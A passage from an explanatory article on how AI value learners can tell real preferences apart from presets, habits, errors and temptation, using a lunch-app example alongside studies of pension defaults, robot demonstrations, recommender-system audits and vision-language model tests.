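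Goldin and Reck applied the method to data from Madrian and Shea's company. In their slightly different sample, 49.1% of employees enrolled when they had to opt in and 85.9% when they had to opt out. About 63% therefore chose consistently, and 78% of those wanted to enrol.

The third assumption is the weakest, because a bias that operates under both presets looks like a preference. An employee may refuse a pension under either preset because they give too much weight to money today. Someone with a strong soup habit may switch a preset sandwich to soup every day without thinking about either. A choice that survives a change of preset was not caused by the preset, but it could still be a habit, a script or a mistake.

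Goldin and Reck have some evidence that they measured more than bias. Employees who left within two years forfeited the company's contributions, the plan's main benefit, so it made sense for those who expected to leave sooner not to enrol. The groups whose members were most likely to leave within two years were also the least likely to want to enrol, and this relationship accounted for over 90% of the variation between groups.

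### Why the other employees may want something else

There are two good reasons to doubt that 80% of the preset-followers also want to enrol. First, people who pay attention to forms may differ from people who don't. At the company, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000, and among consistent choosers, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to want to enrol. Second, some employees may have more at stake than others. An employee who plans to leave next year may slightly prefer to stay out, but not enough to fill in a form, while one who expects to stay for decades has far more to lose from the wrong preset. In that case, people who want a pension will be overrepresented among the consistent choosers.

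One remedy is to compare people who are alike in other respects. Suppose half the employees in the example are well paid, and 60% of these enrol under opt-in and 95% under opt-out. For the rest, the figures are 20% and 85%, which keeps the overall averages at 40% and 90%. The method then gives the share of consistent choosers who want to enrol as 60/65, or 92%, among the well paid and 20/35, or 57%, among the rest. If preset-followers want the same as consistent choosers on similar pay, about 75% of the workforce wants to enrol, rather than 80%.

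When Goldin and Reck made this adjustment for pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 75% of all employees wanted to enrol. They also tried a model in which the remaining differences in consistency came entirely from the stakes. Under that model, only 56% of preset-followers and 69% of all employees wanted to enrol. We cannot tell from the data which model is right, but both imply that most employees wanted the pension.

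A company can also change how many people follow the preset. Suppose it replaces a long form with a single button, and enrolment becomes 50% under opt-in and 70% under opt-out. Now 50% always enrol, 30% never do and only 20% follow the preset. The simpler form has made another 30% of the workforce choose consistently. A third of them (10% of the workforce) want to enrol, compared with 80% of the original consistent choosers, so applying the 80% figure to the whole workforce would have been a serious mistake. The possible range for the share of the whole workforce that wants to enrol also narrows, from 40–90% to 50–70%. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument. It must make people more consistent without making anyone less consistent or changing what they want.

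### Why people accept a preset

How much accepting a preset reveals about someone's preference depends on why they accepted it. If the employee never looked at the screen, accepting the preset reveals nothing about whether they wanted soup. White et al.'s result suggests giving more weight to a preset that someone keeps after taking their time, although a long delay may only mean that they left the phone open without reading it.

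When switching takes effort, leaving the preset soup in place shows at most that the sandwich isn't worth the trouble. If switching is hard, the choice is almost useless as evidence of what someone prefers. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. Remaining a donor under the later rule is much weaker evidence of wanting to be one. Choi and colleagues describe a model of American pension plans by Choukhmane, which uses a switching cost of $250 to help explain why new employees keep the preset, whether or not it enrols them. The same cost helps explain why those outside the plan join later, as they come closer to being allowed to keep the employer's contributions.

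People may also take the preset as advice. An employee who thinks "they must have picked the good one" wants a good lunch and trusts the kitchen to choose it. The order is then better evidence of that trust than of a preference for soup, and it may change if the employee learns that a program picked the preset at random. Madrian and Shea thought employees had partly taken the default as investment advice. Goldin and Reck doubt it, because employees whom the company had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the default rate. That is reasonable evidence, but those employees may never have noticed a default that didn't apply to them.

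A preset can also seem like something the person already has, so changing it feels like a loss. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two raters judge how much the preset in each study looked like advice, looked like the status quo or saved people effort. Presets had larger effects when they looked more like advice or the status quo. Saving effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much.

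Finally, the employee may be indifferent. If they know both dishes, notice the preset and could change it with one tap, but keep it whether it is soup or a sandwich, that suggests they like the two about equally. A learner should record this as a finding, since it means the employee won't mind much if the kitchen runs out of one of them.

### What acceptance and departure are worth

Suppose the employee using the lunch app looks at the order on one day in five and otherwise leaves the preset alone. The learner has to infer whether the employee likes soup one unit more or one unit less than the sandwich. With β = 1, an employee who looks picks soup with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

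When soup is preset, the employee gets soup on every day they don't look and on some of the days they do. The probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.73, or 0.95, if they like soup more, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.27, or 0.85, if they like it less. Accepting the soup is therefore only 1.1 times as likely if they like soup more. When the sandwich is preset, they get soup only by looking and changing the order. The probabilities are then 0.15 and 0.05, and the factor is 2.7. About ten acceptances of preset soup provide as much evidence that they like soup more as one switch from the sandwich.

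So the app should store the preset with every order and note whether the employee changed it. It should give departures close to the weight of an ordinary choice and count acceptances as weak evidence. It should also vary the preset, or at least use days when the preset changes for other reasons. Say soup is preset on 20 days and the employee has soup on 19 of them, while on 20 days with a preset sandwich they switch to soup three times. Pooling all 40 orders gives 22 soups and 18 sandwiches, and a utility gap of just 0.2, because each dish was preset equally often and the employee usually accepted the preset. Of the four departures, three were to soup and one was to the sandwich. By Goldin and Reck's formula, with days in place of people, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. The usual 95% interval runs from about −1.1 to 3.3, so four departures are not enough to be sure that the employee likes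 soup better, but the interval at least shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the learner had only the 20 days with soup preset, it would have estimated the gap at 2.9 from 19 soups and one sandwich.

An app that presets whatever it predicts the employee will want can also end up counting its own guesses as evidence. If it presets soup and the employee doesn't look, the app counts the order as confirmation and presets soup again. It would avoid this if it counted only orders where the employee changed the preset.

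### The cost of varying the preset

The experiment gives employees meals they may not want. On the 20 days with a preset sandwich, an employee who looks one day in five will get about 16 sandwiches without having chosen them. If they value soup at 1.1 euros more than a sandwich, they lose nearly 18 euros' worth of enjoyment, and the learner observes only four departures from the preset in all 40 days. The learner could instead ask the employee to compare the two dishes, which would take ten seconds.

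For lunch, the company might reasonably vary the preset if employees agree beforehand, can switch with one tap and are never preset a dish that they are allergic to or avoid on principle. Assigning pension defaults at random to find out what people want would be much harder to defend. The people who follow the preset bear the cost if it is wrong, and at the company Madrian and Shea studied, the lowest-paid employees were the most likely to follow it. For pensions, the learner can use changes that an employer makes anyway, as Madrian and Shea did, provided that the people who joined before the change are similar to those who joined after it.

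The app could also preselect neither dish, so that nobody gets a lunch without choosing. This takes everyone some time, and people in a hurry may tap whichever dish is listed first, which makes the order of the list a frame as well. Occasional days without a preset are still worthwhile, particularly for an employee who hasn't changed one in months.

Telling people about the preset is another safeguard. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of intent among the features that designers choose, and raises the question of whether making a default more legitimate also makes it less effective. A less effective default would be a drawback for a company that wants to steer people towards soup, but it would help a value learner, because each employee who stops following the preset and starts choosing gives the learner better evidence.

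## Combining the cues in one statistical learner

The cues to why someone acted often conflict. A fast tap on the soup button suggests habit, but if the employee also paid a surcharge, they probably wanted the soup. A value learner can combine such cues by using a gate, weighting each act, or doing joint inference.

A gate discards every act that fails a test and treats the rest as free choices. For example, it might drop all food orders that took less than a second. Such a rule is easy to check, but it ignores an order that took 0.9 seconds and gives full weight to one that took 1.1 seconds. It also loses any evidence of preference in the discarded orders. A habitual order for soup, for instance, could still show the liking for soup that started the habit.

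A weight counts each act as a fraction of a choice, as when the learner counted 19 habitual soups as three considered choices. But if the employee's thumb slipped from the sandwich button to the soup button, the order is evidence that they wanted the sandwich, and a weight between 0 and 1 can only weaken it as evidence for the soup. The learner also has to set the weight before it knows what the employee likes, even though knowing this would help it choose the weight. Nine bowls of a soup that someone rates badly look more like habit than nine bowls of a soup they praise.

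In joint inference, the learner infers preferences and the causes of behaviour together, so evidence about either can change its estimate of the other. This loses the least information but takes the most work, because the designer has to specify what a habit or a script would lead someone to do. Any mistake in that specification distorts the inferred preference.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes all three options for a robot arm that people teach by moving it. The robot can ignore a push that no preference it knows of would explain, learn less from pushes that it probably cannot explain, or keep a joint belief about what the person wants and how well that explains their behaviour. Bobu and colleagues used the third option for demonstrations, which the computer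 could analyse afterwards, and the second for pushes, because the arm had to respond while it was moving.

### The mixture model

Joint inference needs a formula that allows for several causes of the same act:

P(a) = Σ P(z) P(a | z, θ)

Here *a* is the act, *z* is the process that produced it, and θ is the person's preference. P(z) is the probability of process *z*, and P(a | z, θ) is the probability that this process would lead to the act, given the person's preference. The sum runs over all the processes.

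Some cues, such as a busy day, change how likely each process is. Others, such as which dish is preset, change what a process would produce. The table shows both kinds for one lunch, with invented probabilities. The employee usually orders soup and likes it one unit more than the sandwich. Soup is preset, and the manager is having the sandwich.

| Process | Cues to its probability | What determines the order | Probability of process | Chance of soup |
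|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Time to think, an unfamiliar menu | Preference, price, available dishes | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Habit | Many repetitions, a busy day | The usual order at this time and place | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Script | A manager at the table | The manager's order | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Default | A preset the employee rarely changes | The preset dish | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Error | A cancellation within seconds | Neighbouring buttons, similar names | 0.05 | 0.50 |

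Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives a 0.76 chance of soup. Planning accounts for 0.29 of that 0.76, so if the employee gets soup, there is a 38% chance that they planned it. If the sandwich had been preset, the default process could not have produced soup, and the chance that they planned it would be 57%.

The learner can then calculate how much evidence the order gives about preference. If the employee liked soup one unit less than the sandwich, planning would lead to soup with probability 0.27 instead of 0.73. When soup is preset, the order is therefore 1.3 times as likely from someone who prefers soup as from someone who prefers the sandwich. When the sandwich is preset, it is 1.6 times as likely. If the learner assumed that people plan every order, the factor would be 2.7.

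This version is deliberately simple. A fuller version would make the habit depend on what the employee liked when the habit formed, and could replace the error row with Alanqary and colleagues' model of mistaken goals, plans and actions.

### Three more bowls of soup

Suppose the learner assigns a probability of 0.6 to the employee planning lunch and 0.4 to them ordering out of habit. The soup recipe then gets worse, and the employee tastes the new soup and rates it below the sandwich. A planner would now order soup with probability 0.3, and someone with a habit would order it with probability 0.9.

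The employee orders soup three more times. The probability that the employee is planning and orders soup all three times is 0.6 × 0.3³, or 0.016. For habit, it is 0.4 × 0.9³, or 0.292. Dividing 0.292 by the sum of the two gives a probability of habit of about 0.95, up from 0.67 after the first of these orders and 0.86 after the second.

This calculation assumes that the same process produced all three orders. If the employee could switch between planning and habit at random each day, the probability that habit produced any given order would stay at 0.67, however many orders followed. Habits last, so the learner should model the process as carrying over from one day to the next.

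The figure of 0.95 also takes for granted that the employee now prefers the sandwich. Suppose instead that they never rated the new soup, and the learner thinks it equally likely that they still like soup as much as before. In that case, a planner would order it with probability 0.95. The three orders now have to inform the learner about both preference and process:

| | Still likes soup | Now prefers the sandwich | Total |
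|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 46% | 1% | 48% |
| Habit | 26% | 26% | 52% |
| Total | 72% | 28% | 100% |

(The planning row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) A learner without a habit process would have assigned a 97% probability to the employee still liking the soup. The mixture model assigns only 72%, but it also assigns habit a much lower probability than before. The learner needs separate evidence that the soup got worse for this employee, and a rating provides it. If the rating leaves only a 10% chance that the employee still likes the soup, three more orders raise this to 23% in the mixture model. Without the habit process, the same orders would raise it to 78%, overriding the employee's rating.

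The result also depends on when the employee learned of the new recipe. If they placed all three orders on Monday morning, before hearing about the change or tasting it, a planner would have repeated the order with probability 0.95 each time. The probability of habit then falls slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36. If they ordered one day at a time and discovered the change by eating the first bowl, ignorance can explain only the first order, and the probability of habit rises to 0.85.

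Rawat and Rust warn that methods which learn rewards directly from recorded behaviour without modelling people's expectations usually assume that those expectations are accurate. Such a method would mistake the employee's ignorance for liking. Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves by assuming they want to win the game. The lunch app can't assume what the employee wants, but it can record whether they opened the message about the new recipe.

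### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues put false beliefs and temptation into the model of the person. In their model, a reward that is *d* steps away counts for only part of its full value:

value now = full value / (1 + kd)

A larger *k* means more impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, 100 dollars today is worth 100, and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55. Thirty days earlier, the same two sums are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger one but takes the smaller one when the day comes.

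Some people foresee this change of mind and others don't. In the doughnut-shop maps, the agent who gives in at the shop door doesn't foresee it, and the one who takes the longer route does. The computer applies Bayes' rule to combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random noise, rather than to preferences alone.

In one test, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking the long way round to the café. The model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% said the agent preferred the café, even though it had eaten at the doughnut shop twice as often. That share is not reliably more than half.

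In another experiment, 71 people saw a single trip, with no information about what the agent knew or usually ate, and explained it in their own words. They suggested temptation less often than a false belief, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open, or a simple preference for one shop over another. The model's three leading explanations for each trip were the same as theirs. Temptation fits only a narrow range of preferences, because the agent must like the café enough to set out for it but not enough to walk past the doughnuts.

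These experiments test the model only against human judgement, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

### People who are still learning what they like

A new employee who is still learning what they like may try every dish before settling on soup. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can infer from such a person, using two models of how people learn.

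In the first model, the person's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify the best option by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. If the best and worst options differ by at most one unit, the observer's total loss is at most one unit more than the person's.

Without further assumptions, the observer can't learn how much the person likes the other options. In the proof, a person always chooses soup. They would make the same choices whether they liked soup much more than everything else or liked all the dishes equally. Any guess the observer makes about the strength of these preferences will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, and more data will not help. If the soup runs out, the app has no basis for choosing what to offer instead.

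The second model assumes that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of each dish that become accurate over time. Such a person still orders inferior dishes now and then, so the observer can work backwards from how often they choose each dish:

R(a) = [ln p(a) − average of ln p] / β

Here R(a) is the inferred reward of option *a*, p(a) is its share of past choices, and the average runs over all the options. With β = 1 and shares of 60% for soup, 30% for sandwiches and 10% for curry, the rewards are about 0.8, 0.1 and −1.0. As before, only the differences between rewards matter.

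The observer's average error shrinks towards zero as choices accumulate, provided the observer knows β and the person has tried every option. The observer doesn't need to delete the early experiments, because later choices outnumber them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that an observer could also learn to predict such a person's choice probabilities with a similar guarantee, but they have not proved it.

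Both models assume that a dish's value stays fixed and that the person's choices improve. An employee who stops paying attention after the third week and keeps ordering the same soup may satisfy neither assumption.

### Agent or device

A more basic question is whether explaining a behaviour requires a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation. One treats the system as a device that follows fixed rules, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". The other treats it as an agent that tries to reach a goal and usually takes the best next step towards it.

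They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations covered every possible table of reactions to what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. The agent explanations covered four goals, one for reaching each balloon. The computer started with equal probability on the two kinds, averaged over the explanations within each kind, and applied Bayes' rule to the triangle's path.

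The odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 940 to one in favour of an agent when it went straight to a balloon. An inefficient path could also favour an agent. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds for an agent were nearly 100,000 to one, because fixed reactions could hardly have got it there.

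In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The computer rated the triangle as more likely to be a device than an agent when its model allowed agents only one goal, and the reverse when the model allowed their goals to change. So a value learner with too simple a model of planning may wrongly conclude that someone isn't planning.

The result also depends on which goals the learner considers. The learner classed a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but "stay near the walls" was not among its four candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues warn that some starting assumptions penalise devices so heavily that the learner classes everything as an agent.

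For the lunch app, "at the noon reminder, tap soup" is a device explanation and "get the lunch I like best" is an agent explanation. If the menu is the same every day, both explanations predict the same orders. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a definition of agency by Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent would change its behaviour if it knew that its actions had different effects. This suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. The devaluation test applies the same idea to a single habit.

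### When no preference fits

A learner that compares two explanations will always favour one, even if both are poor. When Orseau and colleagues made the triangle move at random for 100 steps, the computer assigned a 92% probability to the device explanation. Yet assigning equal probability to each of the four directions would have predicted the path better than either explanation. A value learner should therefore also check how well its best explanation predicts the behaviour.

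Checking whether some preference fits the data is too easy a test. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can reproduce any behaviour by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the lunch record, that means a reward of ln 0.95 for soup and ln 0.05 for the sandwich. The test is informative only when the learner limits which preferences are possible.

Bobu and colleagues do this by giving the robot a short list of things people might care about and letting it estimate β along with the preference. They fix the overall strength of the preference, since a weak preference and a low β would otherwise predict the same behaviour. If every preference based on the list fits only with a low β, the person probably cares about something that isn't on it.

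They tried this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right preference with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot did not consider, β was low for every preference.

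The method failed when the two distances were correlated. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. It can also mistake clumsiness for a missing preference. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the ideal movement by the robot's measure was to lower it immediately. A single demonstration therefore often looked noisy, though combining all 12 demonstrations identified the right preference.

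Another 12 people corrected the arm while it moved. The robot that estimated β made fewer unwanted changes than one with a fixed β when people corrected something that was not on its list, and the two performed about equally well when the correction was on the list. But a robot that ignores a correction it can't explain doesn't learn what the person wanted.

Suppose an employee using the lunch app orders soup on ten cold days and a sandwich on ten warm ones. A learner that doesn't record the weather will find that no preference predicts the orders well, and might conclude that the employee doesn't care which they eat. Adding more possible preferences would help it find the right one, but could also hide the problem, because a large enough list contains a preference that fits almost any record. A low β also doesn't show whether a preference is missing from the list or the model of how people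 choose is wrong.

Another warning sign is an estimate that ends up at the edge of the range of preferences the robot started with. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) proves that this happens if the true preference is outside that range and the robot narrows the range with each correction. Similarly, if the app assumes that soup is worth at most five euros more than a sandwich and its estimate of the difference keeps ending up at five, the limit is probably too low.

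*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for gaps in a person's teaching by giving each feature of a task its own β. Features that people attend to tend to vary little between demonstrations, while neglected ones vary widely. If the distance from the laptop varies widely, the person could be indifferent to it or could have been busy keeping the cup upright, and the robot cannot tell which from the demonstrations alone. It therefore says which feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take that feature into account. This recovered people's preferences better than asking about random features.

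The same researchers made the questions easier to answer in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, treats the neglected ones as unknown, and asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in the neglected features. In simulations where the robot asked few questions, it did up to 30.8% better than a standard method that started from everything the demonstrations seemed to show. Similarly, if an employee always orders vegetarian food but varies how spicy it is, the lunch app could offer a choice between a mild and a hot vegetarian curry.

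### Habits that explain everything, and cues counted twice

A mixture model can go wrong if its habit process is too flexible. Suppose the learner can decide after seeing the record which dish was "usual" on each day. The habit process then fits all 20 orders perfectly. A planning model that initially treats every rate of choosing soup as equally likely gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 420, so the comparison favours habit by 420 to one even though habit explains none of the orders.

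The learner should instead fix the habit process's predictions before the orders arrive. There are about a million ways to assign a usual dish to each of 20 days, so if all are equally probable, the right one has a probability of about one in a million. The orders then favour planning by about 2,500 to one. Orseau and colleagues average over all possible devices for the same reason. A realistic habit process should be narrower still. It should need weeks of repetition, depend on a familiar situation and continue for a while after the outcome gets worse.

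The false beliefs that the learner can attribute to people need similar limits. An employee who orders a sandwich every day might love soup but avoid it because they wrongly believe the kitchen puts peanuts in it. If the learner can assume such a belief to explain any order, no order will ever be evidence against a preference for soup.

Counting the same evidence more than once is a subtler mistake. Suppose a fast tap, an order at exactly noon and an unopened menu are each three times as likely under habit as under planning. If the learner multiplies the three factors, a starting probability of 0.4 for habit rises to 0.95. But a noon meeting could cause all three, and if they always occur together, the learner should apply the factor of three only once, which raises the probability to 0.67.

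Merker and colleagues assume this kind of independence in how much each feature varies between demonstrations. The assumption can mislead the robot if two features vary together, as the distances from the laptop and the person did in the coffee-cup experiment. The lunch app could include the meeting in its model as a common cause or measure how often the cues occur together among employees whose habits it has already tested.

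The learner can also count evidence twice through its starting probability. If it set the probability of habit at 0.4 because the employee had already ordered soup 19 times, it must not use those 19 orders again as evidence of habit.

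## How existing systems handle these cues

The largest systems that learn from behaviour are recommender systems, which choose the posts, films and products that people see. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues write in *Human bias in algorithm design* that designers of these systems usually assume users' behaviour reflects what they want. A click then counts as a preference, whether it came from interest, habit or accident.

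### The Facebook audit

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a system learns from quick, unreflective behaviour by comparing two Facebook algorithms. One orders the posts in a user's feed and learns from how people react as they scroll. The other suggests new friends and learns from decisions that people make more carefully. In a survey, 300 users described choosing friends as more deliberate than reacting to posts on all nine measures, although the overall difference was small (0.22 standard deviations).

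For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer, who noted the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each person who had posted. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts that users rated equally, the feed placed those from friends of the user's own race about 1.2 places higher (95% interval 0.8 to 1.6). The ratings did not differ reliably between own-race friends and other friends. The friend suggestions of 436 users showed no such pattern, and the data rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.2 places.

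The researchers repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. The feed again favoured the user's own group, by 1.1 places. The friend suggestions showed no clear bias, but the sample was too small to exclude one of up to 0.8 places.

Agan and colleagues conclude that the feed had learned a bias its users did not consciously want. But people may be closer to friends in their own group, and the feed may be responding to that closeness. The result held for posts from people outside the family, but this rules out only family closeness. The two algorithms also differ in more than how carefully people use them, since one ranks posts from existing friends and the other ranks potential new friends.

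A laboratory version isolated time pressure. In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested a race and gender. Some had 15 minutes and a slow clock, and others had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, and rushed people were 3.1 points more likely. If those two estimates are about equally precise, the difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the figures were 0.8 points for those with plenty of time and 0.5 for those who were rushed, and neither differed reliably from zero.

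Agan and colleagues then trained ranking programs on these choices. In the first experiment, a program that learned from rushed choices moved own-group recommendations up 2.7 places, while one that learned from unhurried choices moved them up about one place. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9, even though the choices themselves had shown no reliable bias. Averaging over many similar choices can reveal a small bias that individual variation hides, but it can also turn a chance difference in the training data into a clear difference in rank. The second experiment therefore adds little support for the effect of time pressure.

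### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A platform can misread its users even if its only goal is their happiness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a model of a user who has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay on the platform.

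The reflective self gets value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and each item also takes time that is worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. The impulsive self keeps the user scrolling with probability *p*, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. The expected length of a session, L, and the reflective self's expected satisfaction, S, are

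L = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants. The second covers the part after that, when the user gains nothing and loses time. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, making the items harder to resist has this effect:

| Chance that an item grabs the impulsive self | Items viewed | Satisfaction |
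|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Above 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the reflective self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stays away. When a platform can change only *p*, the setting that produces the longest sessions provably leaves the user with zero satisfaction. That would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

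Longer sessions can also mean that users are more satisfied. If *p* is zero and the platform finds items that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.95, sessions last 20 items and satisfaction is 20. A platform that measures only session lengths can't distinguish this improvement from the change that drove satisfaction to zero. The two changes often happen together, because a gripping video may also be a better one. When the model includes both, satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls.

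In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, so a return visit is better evidence of satisfaction than a long session. It is still weak evidence, because the user in the table returns as readily for a satisfaction of 1 as for 10. Opening a real app can also be a habit. Morewedge and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards, the participants used it 22% less and reported feeling better, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habitual.

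### Correcting clicks with considered judgements

Agan and colleagues propose two fixes. In the first, a platform asks a small sample of users how much they want to see particular posts, and compares their answers with their clicks. It then learns which kinds of post get more clicks than the answers justify, and corrects the ranking of similar posts for everyone. A few thousand answers could therefore improve a system that learns from billions of clicks.

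The second repair compares behaviours that take different amounts of thought. According to a 2021 newspaper report, TikTok's formula combined predictions of whether a user would like a video, comment on it or keep watching it. If watching and commenting suggest different preferences, the platform can estimate how the preference changes as behaviour becomes more deliberate, and extend that trend.

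The lunch app could extrapolate to zero automaticity from orders placed at noon and orders placed the evening before. For example, employees might rate noon orders at 0.8 and evening orders at 0.4 on a scale of automaticity from 0 to 1. With β = 1, one employee's noon orders might give a utility gap of 2.9 in favour of soup, and their evening orders a gap of 1.9. The gap falls by 1.0 as automaticity falls by 0.4, so a straight line reaches 0.9 at zero automaticity. But the relationship may not be linear, and the employee may want something different in the evening because they aren't hungry.

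Agan and colleagues offer these methods as illustrations and do not test them. Morewedge and colleagues add a warning that applies to both. Netflix users tend to put highbrow films on their watch lists and then stream something lighter. Adding a film to a list takes more thought than pressing play, but it commits the person to nothing and may express who they would like to be more than what they want to watch.

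They also suggest comparing new users with experienced ones, which could reveal habits. If people who have used the lunch app for a year ignore a new dish that newcomers with similar tastes order often, some of the experienced users are probably no longer reading the menu.

### Reading goals from movement

A household robot has to interpret movements as well as clicks. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues tested whether machines could interpret movements as infants do. They used the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of six tasks in which simple shapes move around a grid. The researchers collected 288 responses from 11-month-olds and tested three neural networks on the same films, after training the networks on thousands of simpler ones. They measured each network's surprise by its error in predicting the next movement or frame.

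One task repeated Woodward's swap of two objects. Infants looked longer when the shape went to the new object, whereas the networks' surprise scores were higher when it went to the old object in its new place. The networks also did not show the infants' general expectation that agents take efficient routes. The infants' results were reliable in only two of the six tasks, the swap and the efficient route, so differences between infants and networks on the other four are hard to interpret.

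Those networks were small, specialised and from an earlier period of AI. Researchers have since given similar tests to vision-language models, which handle pictures or video as well as text. For *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made films of two shapes that push objects around, help each other or get in each other's way. Two hundred people correctly identified a shape's goal from 36 possibilities 78% of the time.

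The researchers also built a program that proposes each shape's goal, strength and attitude to the other shape. It simulates how such shapes would move and favours the proposals whose simulated paths come closest to the real ones. The probabilities it gave to the possible goals correlated at 0.82 with the spread of people's answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, the correlation was below 0.6. When two shapes wanted the same object in different places, the program identified their goals 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Its errors often came from inferring that one shape only wanted to thwart the other.

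Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on animated triangles. The models' descriptions were close to those of adults when one triangle chased or followed another, but they described far less intention than adults did when one coaxed or mocked another, scoring 2.3 out of 5 against the adults' 4.3. The format may explain part of this gap, since the models saw each film as 16 still pictures and other language models graded the answers. However, in a check with four of the models, reversing the order of the pictures hardly changed the average score, so the models may have been recognising familiar patterns of movement without following what happened.

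Zhang and colleagues' other task matters more for a lunch app. The models saw a table with coloured blocks, one hidden from a person on the far side. They could usually list the blocks the person could see (71% correct). But when the person asked for "the largest block", they chose correctly only 12% of the time, mostly picking the block the person couldn't see. Seven of the nine models never got it right, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. When the researchers made the models first list the blocks the person could see, the average rose to 59%.

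A language model that reads lunch records could make the same mistake. It might correctly state that the sandwich was on a screen the employee never opened, yet still count the soup order as a rejection of the sandwich. The remedy from the block task is easy to copy by having the model list the dishes the employee could see before it infers anything from the order.

*PsycheMME* (2026) tested 17 models on videos of social situations, and all eight proprietary models scored above 88% on the part labelled grounding. They differed more in judging needs, timing and actions. Gemini 3.6 beat Gemini Pro by only half a point on grounding, but by nearly ten points on needs. Stronger models have appeared since Zhang and colleagues ran their tests, so the failures they found may not last. Passing such tests would show that a model can tell what a movement is for, but a value learner also has to recognise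 when someone pressed a button without choosing anything.

### Assistants that learn from logs

A language-model assistant may learn about its user from chats, calendars and purchase records, but these can reflect default settings as well as the user's preferences. For example, an assistant might always propose 30-minute meetings, and its user might accept nine proposals out of ten. If the assistant then stores the note "prefers 30-minute meetings", the note omits the fact that 30 minutes was the preset, so nobody who reads only the note can correct the mistake later.

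Existing systems often lack the information they would need to use these cues. Some programs learn to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses, and some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. In 2023, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and their co-authors knew of no such program that accounted for fatigue. As far as they knew, the training data typically did not record how long the radiologist had been working.

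A company can test whether an assistant separates presets, errors and habits from choices by giving it records whose causes are known. Two logs could each contain 19 soups and one sandwich. In the first, the employee picks every meal from an open menu. In the second, soup is preset and the employee opens the menu only once, to order the sandwich. The second log should leave the assistant much less confident that the employee would pick soup from a menu with no preset. If it gives the same answer for both, it has ignored the preset. A third log could include two soups that the employee cancelled within seconds. A fourth could change an irrelevant detail, such as the button's colour, to check that the assistant doesn't lower its estimate whenever a log looks different.

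The company should then let the assistant order lunch. As the block task showed, a model can correctly answer a question about someone's situation and still fail to use the answer when it acts.

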